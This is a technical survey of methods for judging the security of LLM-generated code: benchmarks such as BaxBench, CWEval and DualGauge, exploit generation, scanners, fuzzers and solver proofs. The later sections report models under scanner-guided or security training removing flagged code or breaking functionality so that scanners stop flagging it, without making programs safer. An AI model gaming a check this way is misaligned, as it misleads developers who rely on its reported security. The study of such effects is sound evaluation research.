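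The score at k = 1 is the relevant one for a developer who accepts the first answer. The score of 0.92 matters only to someone who generates five programs and can tell which of them is secure. Functional tests can't identify the secure program, because insecure ones may pass too. The developer would need security tests for the task, which most developers don't have.

The choice of k can reverse a ranking. In Peng and colleagues' results, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 35.3% at k = 1 and the small model CodeLlama 7B scored 13.8%. At k = 50, CodeLlama scored 58.4% and Gemini 51.8%.

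Comparing two values of k also shows how a model's failures are spread across tasks. A model that always solves one task and never solves another scores 0.50 at every k. A model that solves each task half the time also scores 0.50 at k = 1, but its score rises to about 0.97 with five attempts (k = 5).

### Why function has to come first

In the outline of the calculator test, the loop skips to the next attack when the server replies with an error status. If the server answers every request with an error, every attack fails and the test ends with "no flaw found". A server that never starts can't be successfully attacked either. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a program that always returns the same value and so may never reach the dangerous operation.

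BaxBench and CWEval therefore count a program as secure only if it also passes the functional tests for the same task. Testing function and security on separate tasks can miss a loss of function. In an evaluation that used separate tasks, CodeLlama wrote safer code after training with SafeCoder, a method for teaching models to write secure code, and did as well as before on ordinary programming tasks. On CWEval, however, the share of its programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among the working programs, the secure share barely changed, from 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations, which ordinary programming tasks seldom require.

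When a benchmark requires programs to work, a program can fail for reasons other than flaws in its code. Patir and colleagues reviewed 120 C++ programs that had failed in their benchmark, DualGauge. In 22 cases the test environment lacked a library that the program needed, and in 2 the test system had malfunctioned, so a fifth of the failures weren't evidence about the model's performance.

### Why exploits give an upper bound on security

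Vero and colleagues describe their functional-and-secure rate as a strict upper bound on the true rate, because programs that withstand the attacks may have other flaws.

The argument needs tests that never reject a good program. With all terms as shares of the programs tested,

measured rate = true rate + flawed programs accepted − good programs rejected

The measured rate is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if the tests reject no good programs. If they do reject some, the rate is an upper bound only as long as the flawed programs they accept outnumber the good ones they reject.

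Faulty functional tests also fail good programs, and von Arx and colleagues found two such tests in BaxBench. One sent emails with extra line breaks that violate the email standard, so programs that followed the standard rejected them. The other treated an animation's frame durations, which were in milliseconds, as seconds, so nearly all programs failed. Both faults lower the functional-and-secure rate even though they are unrelated to security.

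### Testing the bound with AutoBaxBuilder

To find out how much the experts' exploits miss, someone has to attack the same programs in other ways. AutoBaxBuilder made this possible on a large scale. It creates an exploit in these steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the task description and several working solutions by different models, and lists likely weaknesses.
2. It writes an exploit for one weakness and runs it against one of the solutions.
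3. It judges from the code and the logs whether the exploit gave the right verdict.
4. It then makes a contrasting version of the solution, repairing the weakness if it was present or introducing it if it wasn't. For this step, it receives a description of the weakness but not the exploit.
5. The system keeps the exploit only if it succeeds on the vulnerable version and fails on the secure one. Otherwise GPT-5 revises the exploit, and after five rounds the system discards it.

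Von Arx and colleagues had the system write new tests for all 28 BaxBench scenarios, then ran its exploits and the experts' exploits on the same programs. The generated exploits flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure. If all of those programs are vulnerable, the experts' exploits missed more than half of them.

Some of the additional finds are flaws the experts clearly overlooked. In one scenario, the task is to write a server that searches files for a given text. The experts tested whether a visitor could reach files outside the permitted folder. GPT-5 wrote an exploit that slips a second command into the search text, in case the program passes that text to `grep`, a command-line search tool. In another scenario, users upload images for others to view. The experts uploaded one malicious web page in place of an image, while the generated test also uploaded two images in SVG,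 a format that can contain scripts.

Part of this twofold difference comes from a broader definition of "insecure" rather than from better attacks. The generated exploits most often flagged improper input validation, which the experts had tested for in only two of the 28 scenarios. A program that accepts a malformed email address has this weakness, but an attacker may gain nothing from it.

The generated exploits also missed 164 programs that the experts' exploits had caught, out of 2,227 that passed both sets of functional tests. The flaw they missed most often was unprotected passwords, because GPT-5 never proposed looking in the database. About three quarters of the misses arose because the system discarded an exploit that it couldn't get to separate secure solutions from vulnerable ones. This rule keeps out bad exploits, but it also removes some that would have found real flaws.

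Other misses came from exploits that fitted the sample solutions too closely. An exploit for a video application uploads a dangerous file and looks for it under the address `/uploads`. The task description doesn't mention that address, but one of the sample solutions used it. A vulnerable program that stores its uploads elsewhere therefore passes the test.

Two careful sets of exploits for the same tasks each missed flaws that the other found, which strongly supports the claim that a failed attack is little proof of security. Running both sets would lower the upper bound on the share of code that is secure, but a third set might still find new flaws.

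### When an exploit reports a flaw that isn't there

Exploits can produce false positives, although von Arx and colleagues list the absence of them as an advantage. One of the researchers read all 71 exploits that the system had written for BaxBench and found one unsound. It sends a malformed email address to a login page and requires status code 422 in reply. The task description also allows code 401, so the exploit wrongly reports a flaw in programs that reject the address with that code.

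Only one of the 71 exploits was bad, but that rate doesn't show how many programs were wrongly rejected. All three working programs for the login task failed the bad exploit, and the same mistake would have mattered far more in a task with 200 working programs. In a later review, raters judged 96.8% of exploits sound. Von Arx and colleagues conclude that removing the unsound ones could raise the secure share by at most 3.2%, but that doesn't follow, because one unsound exploit can cause every program in its scenario to be rejected.

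Resource exhaustion is the largest source of doubtful verdicts. The usual test sends requests to a server and reports a flaw if memory use passes a threshold. The experts mostly looked for small inputs that consume a lot of memory, which is a real defect, while the generated tests often just sent many requests at once. A busy server needs more memory, and protection against floods of requests often belongs in the web server's configuration, which the model wasn't asked to write. Von Arx and colleagues found that such tests were often spurious in both the expert and generated sets, and left resource exhaustion out of their main results.

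Some exploits also succeed without doing harm. One generated scenario asks for a service that returns a small SVG image with a label. The exploit puts a script command in the label and succeeds if the command comes back intact. But the task requires the service to send the image as plain text, which a browser displays without running. The script could do harm only if a second website inserted the text into one of its pages. Websites do use such images this way, so the finding is reasonable, but it is more a weakness than a completed attack. The exploit succeeded against about two thirds of the 209 working programs.

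A successful attack thus remains proof of a flaw, but a test's report of success is only as reliable as the outcome it checks for. A developer can act at once on a report of a planted string or a new file, but a report based on memory use or a status code is worth checking against the logs first.

### What passing the tests is worth

Liang and colleagues measured how often programs that pass one set of tests fail another. They took 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks, including CWEval, and divided the tests for each task into a visible and a hidden part. The two parts cover different behaviours or kinds of attack, so a program couldn't pass the hidden tests just by handling the visible inputs. Models then wrote programs under several conditions, with 465 attempts in each of these four:

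| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of those, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Description and visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
| Description, then the logs of all failed visible tests | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| Description, then a selection of the failures | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

The failures include failed functional tests as well as failed security tests. The 5.6% figure is the most comparable to an ordinary benchmark, where the model doesn't see the tests. It is a minimum, because the hidden tests are also limited and a program that passes both parts can still be vulnerable.

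Passing is weaker evidence when the model has seen the tests, possibly because the model writes code to satisfy those particular tests. Still, 316 programs (68%) passed both parts when the model had the visible tests, compared with 201 (43%) when it had only the description. Performance on the hidden tests improved in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and worsened in two. With only 31 tasks, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant.

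One of the programs that failed was meant to check URLs, the kind of task on which CodeQL's rule misfired. It passed every visible test but failed hidden tests that used addresses with several subdomains, a user name before the @ sign, or encoded punctuation. A tester who had thought of only the visible attacks would have accepted it.

Test results can't guide a repair when no test fails. In one condition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the visible tests in all 55 attempts, so it received no feedback and changed nothing. The published rates imply that 10 of the 55 programs failed hidden tests, five of them on security. Liang and colleagues recommend more varied tests rather than more rounds of repair.

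### Letting models write and judge the tests

DualGauge covers a wider range of flaws than BaxBench, partly because models helped write its tests. For each task, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 generated attacks. People then removed the bad ones, corrected others and added missing ones. Each security test specifies an attack and an effect the attack must not have.

A program passes a runtime test if it prevents the attack's effect, whatever defence it uses. In one test, the attack requests a file outside the permitted folder. One program passed by refusing the request, and another by working out the full path and checking that it was inside the folder before opening anything. A third program tried to confine requests by joining the folder's name to the visitor's path, but Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder if the visitor's path starts with a slash, so the program listed the contents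 of `/usr/bin`. A static rule might have accepted that call as a safeguard.

DualGauge relies on a model judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, so a reported success is no longer proof, and DualGauge's security rates aren't upper bounds. On a mix of functional and security tests labelled by people, the judge had a precision of 0.906 and a recall of 0.885, with a pass as the positive result. It therefore wrongly failed about 11.5% of the tests that should have passed. These errors add up because a program counts as secure only if it passes all its security tests. If a task had five such tests and the errors were independent, a fully secure program would pass all five only 54% of the time. Patir and colleagues point out that errors in this direction can't make models look safer than they are, but the errors can make models look considerably less safe.

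DualGauge's tests have to work in Python, C++ and JavaScript, so they cover few flaws specific to one language, such as memory errors in C++.

### Web scanners, fuzzers and sanitizers

General runtime tools don't need a test for each task, which makes them attractive to a developer with a single program. But they can find only flaws that look the same in every application.

In *Evaluating the Efficiency of LLM-Generated Software in Resisting Malicious Attacks*, Niceforo and Cukurtepe (2026) asked three models to write an online shop in Java, with customer accounts, an admin page and image uploads. They then attacked each running shop with ZAP, a free web scanner from the security foundation OWASP. ZAP reported five issues in the shop that GPT-4 wrote without special security instructions. These included a missing Content Security Policy, which tells browsers what scripts a page may run, and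 cookies without a setting that restricts their use by other websites. Both findings are missing secondary protections rather than successful attacks.

Tools other than ZAP produced the more serious findings. A static scanner reported a possible path traversal in the file handling, and a version checker identified the outdated libraries that made up all three critical findings. The path traversal may be a false alarm, or ZAP may never have reached the code, because a scanner can't use administrator pages without an administrator's login. The study looked at one shop per model and prompt, so it gives examples of what ZAP reports but can't be used to measure how much ZAP misses.

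Fuzzers mostly report crashes and errors. In the email function from the section on static scanners, a single quotation mark in the visitor's name breaks the database query and causes a server error, so a fuzzer might well find the flaw. It would find nothing in the refund function from the section on manual review, which returns "Refunded" every time, even if the order has already been refunded. Only someone who knows that a shop should refund an order once would see the flaw.

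A sanitizer detects a memory error only when an input triggers it. CWEval uses handwritten inputs for this, but a fuzzer can generate them automatically. Running a sanitizer with a fuzzer is therefore the best option for C code when nobody has time to write exploits.

| Method | Work needed for each task | A flaw it can find | A flaw it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit test | Write the attack and define the forbidden outcome | A second refund for the same order | Any flaw the tester didn't think of |
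| Web scanner | Little, apart from login details | A missing security header | A second refund |
| Fuzzer | Sometimes a small program to pass in the inputs | A quotation mark that breaks a query | A redirect to evilexample.com |
| Sanitizer | Inputs, by hand or from a fuzzer | A write past the end of a buffer | Any flaw that doesn't affect memory |

### What runtime tests cost

An expert needs about three hours to write the tests for one BaxBench scenario, according to von Arx and colleagues. AutoBaxBuilder takes about two hours of unattended computing and an average of $3.90 in model fees, and a person then spends about 15 minutes checking the result. At $100 an hour, the rate assumed for manual review in the previous section, the expert's version costs about $300 and the generated one about $29.

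A reviewer may be able to tell in fifteen minutes that an exploit is unsound, but judging what it misses is harder. Three of the researchers and a colleague rated the generated exploits for 12 scenarios. They mostly agreed on whether an exploit was sound, but all four agreed on only 23% of the exploits when judging whether they would catch most vulnerable programs. The generated tests therefore give a less certain upper bound, and the saving from generating them doesn't include the time an expert would need to fill the gaps.

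Expert-written tests are cheap for research because the same tests can be reused on many programs. At three hours per scenario and $100 an hour, writing tests for the 28 BaxBench scenarios would take 84 hours and cost $8,400. Vero and colleagues ran eight models ten times and three models once on each of the 392 tasks, which makes 32,536 programs for each version of the prompt. The tests would therefore cost about 26 cents per program. Paying two people to read a program for five minutes each would cost about $17, and a web application takes longer than five minutes to read.

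A developer with one application can't spread the work in this way. In three hours, an expert could read the code thoroughly instead, and might also find flaws that nobody would have thought to attack. Writing exploits becomes worthwhile when a model will rewrite the application many times, because the same tests can run on every new version as long as its interface stays the same.

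## Which flaws does each method find?

Different methods find mostly different flaws in the same program. The best evidence comes from two studies of large, human-written web applications. Smaller studies of AI-generated code suggest the same.

### Four techniques on the same software

Austin (2011), in *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, searched two open-source systems for patient records, OpenEMR and Tolven, with four techniques. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a similar system with nearly four million lines of code. The techniques were:

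- exploratory attacks, in which people try whatever their experience suggests on the running system
- planned attacks, in which people work through a written list of tests
- runtime scanners, such as IBM's AppScan and ZAP
- static scanners, such as Fortify and SonarQube

Neither study included a manual review of the whole code, which Elder and colleagues considered infeasible for a system as large as OpenMRS. The studies therefore compare static scanning with three forms of runtime testing, and can't show what manual review would have found.

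| Flaws found (and flaws per hour) | OpenEMR | Tolven | OpenMRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory attacks | 12 (0.40) | 0 (0) | 185 (2.22) |
| Planned attacks | 63 (0.94) | 37 (0.55) | 37 (0.69) |
| Runtime scanners | 710 (71.0) | 22 (22.0) | 23 (0.55) |
| Static scanners | 1,321 (32.4) | 50 (2.78) | 823 (1.17) |

Austin's summary table swaps the two rates for planned attacks, but the figures above match the counts and hours in the text. For OpenMRS, the hourly rates come from student teams that each worked on part of the system, while the counts come from the whole study.

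Very few flaws were found by more than one technique. Of the 1,371 flaws that Austin found with the static scanner, exploratory attacks also found 5, the runtime scanner 5 and planned attacks 6. Of the 823 that static scanners found in OpenMRS, the other techniques found only one, an error page that reveals details of the system. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013) added a third health-record system to Austin's two, and again the techniques found largely different flaws.

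Part of this separation may come from how the researchers counted flaws. A static scanner reports a line of code, while a runtime scanner reports a page and an input. OpenEMR sends all its database queries through one shared function that doesn't validate input properly. The static scanner reported 984 genuine SQL injections there and the runtime scanner 214, but Austin matched none of the 214 to the 984. Fixing the shared function might remove most of both groups.

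### Why the hourly rates disagree

Runtime scanners found the most flaws per hour in Austin's study and the fewest in the later one. Elder and colleagues counted alerts with the same cause as one vulnerability, and the runtime scanners produced about 34 correct alerts per vulnerability. They suspect that Austin counted alerts instead of vulnerabilities. If the same ratio held for OpenEMR, its rate would fall from 71 flaws an hour to about two.

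The hours, like the flaws, are not comparable across methods. For the runtime scanner, Austin counted only the time spent checking its reports, not the six to eight hours it ran unattended. For planned attacks, Austin counted the full 60 hours that two other researchers had spent developing the test plan towards each system's total, although they wrote the plan only once. The tests took about seven hours per system. If only testing time were counted, the rates would be about 9 flaws an hour for OpenEMR and 5 for Tolven.

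The rate at which a method finds flaws also depends on the tester's skill and the number of false positives. Students using static scanners on OpenMRS found 1.17 flaws an hour, but the researchers estimated their own rate at 18 to 32. On Tolven, Austin spent most of the 18 hours on false positives, because only 50 of the static scanner's 2,315 security warnings were correct. Sixty-two students carried out the exploratory attacks on OpenMRS, while the same technique found nothing in 15 hours on Tolven. A team choosing a method can't use any of these rates to predict its own.

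Counts also don't show how severe the flaws are. Elder and colleagues rated 165 of the 185 exploratory findings as more severe, but only 142 of the static scanners' 823. Counts also depend on what people choose to test. Missing audit records made up 66 of the 100 flaws that planned attacks found in Austin's two systems, but 58 of the plan's 137 tests concerned logging. The OpenMRS plan had only 5 logging tests among 131, and it revealed three logging failures.

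### Generated backends and login pages

In *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) applied all three methods to generated code. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote five versions of five Python web services, 75 in all, for tasks such as handling user roles and taking payments. The prompts didn't mention security. Khan scanned every service with Bandit and Semgrep, then tested the services with Schemathesis, a fuzzer that generates requests from a service's description of its inputs. Finally, Khan read the code of 30 services line by line and attacked them by hand.

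The static scanners flagged 61 of the 75 services. After Khan removed false positives, 107 findings remained:

- 40 hard-coded credentials
- 33 warnings about network binding, the category in which Bandit files its check for the address 0.0.0.0
- 17 overly permissive rules about which other websites may call the service
- 13 cases of poor error handling
- 4 other problems with passwords or credentials

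None of the 107 was an injection, a path traversal or a missing permission check.

The manual stage found different kinds of flaws. One was mass assignment, in which a service copies every field of a request into a database record, so a visitor can set fields such as the account's role. Another was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, including internal ones. DeepSeek's code also had broken object-level authorization, which lets a user reach somebody else's record by changing the record number in a request.

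Khan chose the 30 services by their combined scan scores, taking the three best and three worst for each task. This sample shows which flaws occur, but not how common they are across all 75 services. The manual stage also combined reading the code with attacking the services, so some of its findings may have come from the attacks rather than from manual review.

Ceran (2025), in *Security Evaluation of AI-Generated Code*, applied static and runtime analysis to three PHP login pages, one each from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. The most common problems were insecure design and inadequate security logging, even though the prompt had asked for attention to established security standards. Three pages are too few to compare the methods.

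### Ninety programs from tasks with no flags

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SECDRIFT*, checked what static scanners had left unflagged. Their main question was whether naming an industry in the prompt, such as nuclear power, changes the security of the code, and they found no reliable effect. Six models wrote 4,152 programs for nine tasks, each aimed at one CWE. Bandit and Semgrep flagged 515 programs from three of the tasks and none from the other six.

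The two researchers then labelled 15 programs from each of those six tasks and judged 24 of the 90 vulnerable (27%). They found flaws in 14 of the 15 programs for cross-site scripting, 7 for weak cryptography, 2 for weak randomness, 1 for SQL injection and none for hard-coded credentials or certificate checks. The scanners had therefore flagged no programs in a task where nearly every labelled program was vulnerable, as well as in two tasks where the researchers found no flaws.

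The reviewers initially agreed on 75 of the 90 programs (kappa 0.62), and disagreed mostly about weak cryptography and cross-site scripting. One disputed program hashes passwords with SHA-256 and a random salt but doesn't slow the calculation, which makes stolen hashes easier to crack. Another pair of reviewers might well count a few more or fewer vulnerable programs. These two also knew that no scanner had flagged any of the programs.

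The six tasks produced about two thirds of all the programs. If the sample is typical, the scanners missed roughly 700 vulnerable programs, more than the 515 they flagged.

### The main types of flaw

The table rates how well each method finds each type of flaw when someone uses it competently. The last column lists the methods for which studies have measured something relevant. The other ratings are based on how each method works, and nobody has tested them on the same code.

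| Type of flaw | Manual review | Static scanner | Runtime testing | Measured for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL and command injection | Good | Good on common forms | Good | Static, runtime |
| Cross-site scripting | Good | Uneven | Good | Static, runtime |
| Path traversal | Good | Many false positives | Good if the test checks for a forbidden file | Static, runtime |
| Weak cryptography and randomness | Depends on the reviewer's knowledge | Good on names such as MD5, poor on misuse | Poor | Manual, static |
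| Missing authorization and business logic | Good if the reviewer knows the rules | Poor | Good for people, poor for scanners | Static, runtime |
| Resource exhaustion | Fair | Good on unclosed connections, poor on heavy inputs | Possible, but often doubtful | Static, runtime |
| Hard-coded secrets | Good | Good | Poor | Static |
| Memory and integer errors | Difficult | Poor on unchecked arithmetic | Good if an input triggers the error | Static, runtime |

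Most of the runtime measurements come from the health-record systems, so they may not hold for short generated programs.

### Injection and path traversal

All three methods can find injection flaws. In OpenMRS, exploratory attacks found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws, static scanners found 24 and runtime scanners found 11. Of those 119, 100 were cross-site scripting flaws, which students found quickly by typing scripts into forms. One static scanner reported all 24 of the flaws found by static scanning, while SonarQube, also a static scanner, reported none.

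Cross-site scripting can be hard for a static scanner to recognise in an isolated function, because the function may build HTML from its arguments without any sign that the arguments come from a visitor or that a browser will display the result. This probably explains some of the 14 misses in Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's sample.

The two scanners can be compared directly on path traversal in OpenEMR. The static scanner gave 93 warnings about paths, of which 7 were correct. The runtime scanner reported 18 cases, all genuine and none of them among those 7. A runtime test has the advantage of not needing to recognise the program's defence.

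Some tools report path traversal without testing for it properly. A commercial runtime scanner raised 2,537 path traversal alerts on OpenMRS. None was correct, although 53 pointed to some other flaw. In Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study, all 40 flags on the path traversal task came from Bandit's check B108, which looks for fixed temporary folders such as /tmp. That check doesn't test whether a visitor can reach files outside the permitted folder, so the study may not have measured path traversal.

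### Weak cryptography and randomness

A static scanner can find the name of an outdated algorithm, but the name doesn't show what the algorithm is used for. In Tolven, all 111 of the static scanner's warnings about weak cryptography or randomness were wrong, because the system's security didn't depend on the numbers in question. A scanner can also miss the flaw when a program misuses a sound algorithm, as with the fast SHA-256 password hashes.

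Human reviewers can judge what code is for, but only if they know the subject. In an experiment by Braz and colleagues, between 57% and 68% of reviewers told to look for security problems noticed the use of MD5.

Runtime tests reveal little about weak password hashing or weak random numbers, because a password hash normally never leaves the server and weak random numbers look much like strong ones. A scanner can check the encryption of the connection, and ZAP found one weakness of that kind in OpenMRS. To check how passwords are stored, a tester has to open the database, as the BaxBench tests do.

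### Missing authorization and business logic

The scanners did far worse than people at finding login and identification flaws in OpenMRS, because these flaws have no pattern for a scanner to match. Testers found 13 with planned attacks and 10 with exploratory attacks, while the static scanners found 2 and the runtime scanners found 1.

A fuzzer can detect a service that answers requests without a login. Khan's runtime stage, for example, reported a flaw whenever a private address returned data to a request without credentials. Broken object-level authorization is harder to detect because the attacker is logged in and the reply is an ordinary record. The tester needs two accounts and has to know which record belongs to whom. A reviewer also has to know these access rules, but can look for a permission check in each function that returns a record.

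*Comparative evaluation of approaches & tools for effective security testing of Web applications* rates ZAP as the most effective runtime tool, especially for broken access control, but this only ranks tools against each other. The category is also broad, so a tool can score well in it without detecting that one patient can read another's file. In OpenMRS, it contained 261 findings from static scanners, of which 233 concerned functions that didn't sufficiently restrict the requests they accept. Elder and colleagues rated all 233 as less severe.

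### Resource exhaustion

Some programs run out of resources because they fail to release them. A static scanner found 56 places in OpenMRS where a database connection or similar resource might stay open, often after an error. No other technique found any of them. Tests rarely trigger the errors that cause such leaks.

Other programs fail because a single input requires too much work to process. The static scanner gave 57 denial-of-service warnings for Tolven, all of them wrong. Two students later found a real case, an XML document that makes the server read from `/dev/random`, an endless source of random data. All four of Austin's techniques had missed it. A tester who thinks of such an input can confirm the flaw quickly. Tests that only send many requests and measure memory use are less reliable, as the AutoBaxBuilder results showed.

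### Hard-coded secrets

A password in the source code is visible to anyone who reads it, and a static scanner can search for it. In Khan's study, nearly all of the 40 hard-coded credentials were in the services that handle user roles, where models wrote the administrator's password into the startup code. But the search can produce many false positives. In Austin's two systems, all 373 of the static scanner's warnings about password management were false, and the word "password" in a comment was enough to trigger one.

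An outsider testing the running program can't see a secret written in the code and would have to guess it. Once someone has read the secret in the code, a runtime test can show what an attacker could do with it. Khan's attack plan, for example, used leaked signing keys to forge login tokens and bypass the role checks.

### Memory and integer errors

Buffer overflows and similar memory errors depend on the values that variables can take, so they are hard to judge by reading the code. At runtime, a sanitizer can report a memory error directly, but a web scanner has to infer it from the server's replies. ZAP reported 21 buffer overflows in OpenMRS, all false. OpenMRS runs mainly on Java, which checks array bounds.

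Many of the flaws that *Broken by Default* proved with the solver Z3 were in lines like this one, in C:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves four bytes for each of `n` integers. In 32-bit arithmetic, a result above 4,294,967,295 wraps round and starts again from zero. The study's tool, COBALT, first searches for lines like this that have no check on `n`. It then uses Z3 to check whether any 32-bit value of `n` makes the wrapped result of 4 × `n` smaller than `n`. One such value is 1,073,741,825, for which the result is 4. The program would reserve 4 bytes and then try to store more than a billion integers there.

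### What a solver proof establishes

Z3 proves that the formula has a solution. Whether the program is vulnerable depends on how well the formula describes it:

- The formula lets `n` take any value. It doesn't show that an attacker controls `n`, or that the program can reach this line with such a large number.
- The formula assumes 32-bit sizes. On a 64-bit system, `sizeof(int)` is normally a 64-bit number, so the product is 4,294,967,300 and nothing wraps.

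The formula is also the same for every line of this form, so COBALT's pattern search largely determines which programs count as proved. As a reference label, such a proof is strong evidence of a weakness but weaker evidence of a vulnerability. The researchers built attacks for seven of their findings, and six worked: four memory faults, a cracked password hash and a SQL injection. The successful attacks support only those six findings.

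*Broken by Default* tested CodeQL on 90 cases proved with Z3, 68 in C and 22 in Python, and CodeQL found none. The paper explains its Z3 encoding only for integer overflow, which ordinary Python integers don't have, so it is unclear what Z3 proved about the Python programs. Semgrep caught two proved cases, but only because those programs also called `strcat`, a risky function for joining text.

COBALT selected the cases, which puts CodeQL at a disadvantage because they can't include any flaw that CodeQL finds and COBALT misses. The researchers ran CodeQL on only these 90 of the 250 programs in that part of the study. According to the researchers, CodeQL's overflow queries need a path from untrusted data or a known unsafe pattern. A function that receives `n` as an argument may have neither. The two researchers also founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the study, so they have an interest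 in the comparison.

The result still supports the narrow conclusion that a clean CodeQL report is no evidence that generated C code handles allocation sizes safely. The result doesn't show that CodeQL misses every flaw in generated code, and CodeQL's recall on hand-labelled programs was well above zero.

Models did much better on almost the same set, identifying 70 of 89 programs as vulnerable when they reviewed their own code. But every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always reported a vulnerability would have scored 89 out of 89. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs, but only a test that included secure versions could show whether it had detected the flaw or would flag any program.

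## Does the choice of method change conclusions about models?

The choice of method often changes conclusions about models. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of code that models write for existing projects, reports verdicts from both static analysis and exploits on the same 28,984 working programs. The two methods gave different verdicts on 36.8% of them. The published error rates imply that exploits succeeded against about 75% of the programs, while static analysis flagged about 52%.

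The benchmark compares ways of giving a model information about the project, and their ranking depended on whether static analysis or exploits were used to assess the code. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.56, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, so about 22% of method pairs changed places. ProCC-Multi and CodeGuarder did best under static analysis, while ClaudeCode-Ret and Source-sink did best under exploits. The researchers warn that a study using only static analysis would have favoured methods whose code merely contains defensive patterns.

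### Writing code to satisfy the scanner

Scanner results are least trustworthy when the same scanner has guided the model. Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of passing a scanner's alerts to a model so that it would write safer code:

- Comment: Semgrep checks the program after each new line. After an alert, the researchers' software deletes the code back to an earlier point and inserts a comment that names the issue to avoid.
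- Steering: This works in the same way, but the alert and a recommended fix go into the prompt.
- FDSP: The model finishes the program, reads Bandit's report and tries out fixes until Bandit reports nothing, for at most five rounds.
- FDSP with Semgrep: Semgrep takes Bandit's place.

They compared the results with each model's ordinary output on RiskyPy, whose creators chose tasks that scanners tend to flag. They measured success in two ways, as the share of programs that worked and had no flag from either scanner, and as the share that worked and that a model judge considered secure. Each cell below gives the change in percentage points, first by scanner and then by judge:

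| Strategy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +12.3 / −6.8 | +28.8 / +0.5 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +47.0 / +11.9 | +25.1 / −4.1 |
| FDSP | +27.4 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 | +27.9 / −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +48.4 / +9.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 |

The scanner showed a statistically significant improvement in all 12 comparisons. The judge's verdicts showed one in only two, Steering and FDSP on DeepSeek. Seven of the 12 changes were negative by the judge's verdicts, so the small sample of 73 tasks is not the only reason so few improvements were significant. The judge's mistakes would shrink a real gain, but they can't turn it into a loss if they are equally common before and after the change.

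DeepSeek's results show where the gains in scanner score came from. Without guidance, 52.5% of its programs worked and were rated secure by the judge, but only 10.0% worked and had no scanner flag. So the scanner flagged at least 42.5% of its programs that worked and that the judge rated secure. Clearing those flags could raise the scanner score by 42.5 points without making any program safer.

Other programs were no longer flagged but stayed vulnerable, which happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases in which a Semgrep rule had interrupted Steering. For example, replacing an unsafe `endswith` check with an equivalent slice would clear the alert, but the program would still accept evilexample.com. Some fixes also broke the program. Under Steering, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%.

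On BaxBench, following the scanner's recommendations did more harm, because Semgrep flags a network setting that the tasks require. The models removed this setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore recommendations that conflicted with the task. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications with a Semgrep flag fell from 34.1% to 3.6%. The share that worked and had no Semgrep flag rose only from 43.3% to 44.8%, because nearly all the flags that disappeared were on applications that had stopped working.

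This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The guidance procedure rewards code that the scanner doesn't flag, and there are easier ways to avoid flags than making the code secure. A scanner can still be useful for guidance, as the two significant gains suggest, but a different method has to measure the result. A comparison without a scanner also helps. When DeepSeek criticised and revised its own programs, the share that worked and satisfied the judge rose by 11.0 points, nearly as much as with Steering.

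### Remedies that remove the function

Other methods of producing safer code lose their advantage when researchers test the same programs for both function and security. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), an early version of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, re-tested four of them on two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model on secure and insecure examples. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of words as it writes, and PromSec rewrites the prompt until a scanner reports no problems.

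The researchers used three scanners: CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer. These are the results for PromSec on one set of tasks:

| Share of programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | With PromSec | GPT-4o | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CodeQL flag | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| No Bearer flag | 64.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| No Bandit flag | 75.4% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Passes all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
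| Passes the tests and has no flag from any scanner | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |

A study that used only CodeQL would find that PromSec makes no difference, because nearly every program already passes. With only Bearer, it would find that PromSec helps both models, and with only Bandit, that it helps just GPT-3.5. The last row shows that both models wrote fewer programs that were usable and unflagged.

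To find out why, Dai and colleagues read 183 programs by the model DeepSeek-Coder. All of them worked but were flagged before the researchers applied one of the four methods, and afterwards they were broken but not flagged. In 143 of them (78%), the code that had caused the flag was missing. In one example, CodeGuard+ left only the imports and the first line of the function, which no scanner would flag.

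CodeGuard+ did raise the combined score for CodeLlama and Mistral on one set of tasks, although the researchers had helped it by choosing its instructions based on the weaknesses that scanners had found in the base model's code. The security half of the combined score also comes from scanners, so the score can't show how many of the remaining programs are secure.

In the CWEval tests by Peng and colleagues, SafeCoder likewise roughly halved the share of CodeLlama's programs that were both working and secure. Even with 50 attempts per task, SafeCoder reduced the chance of getting at least one such program from 58% to 24%. Dai and colleagues also found that SafeCoder cut CodeLlama's functional score by more than half on one of their sets, so the loss isn't limited to CWEval.

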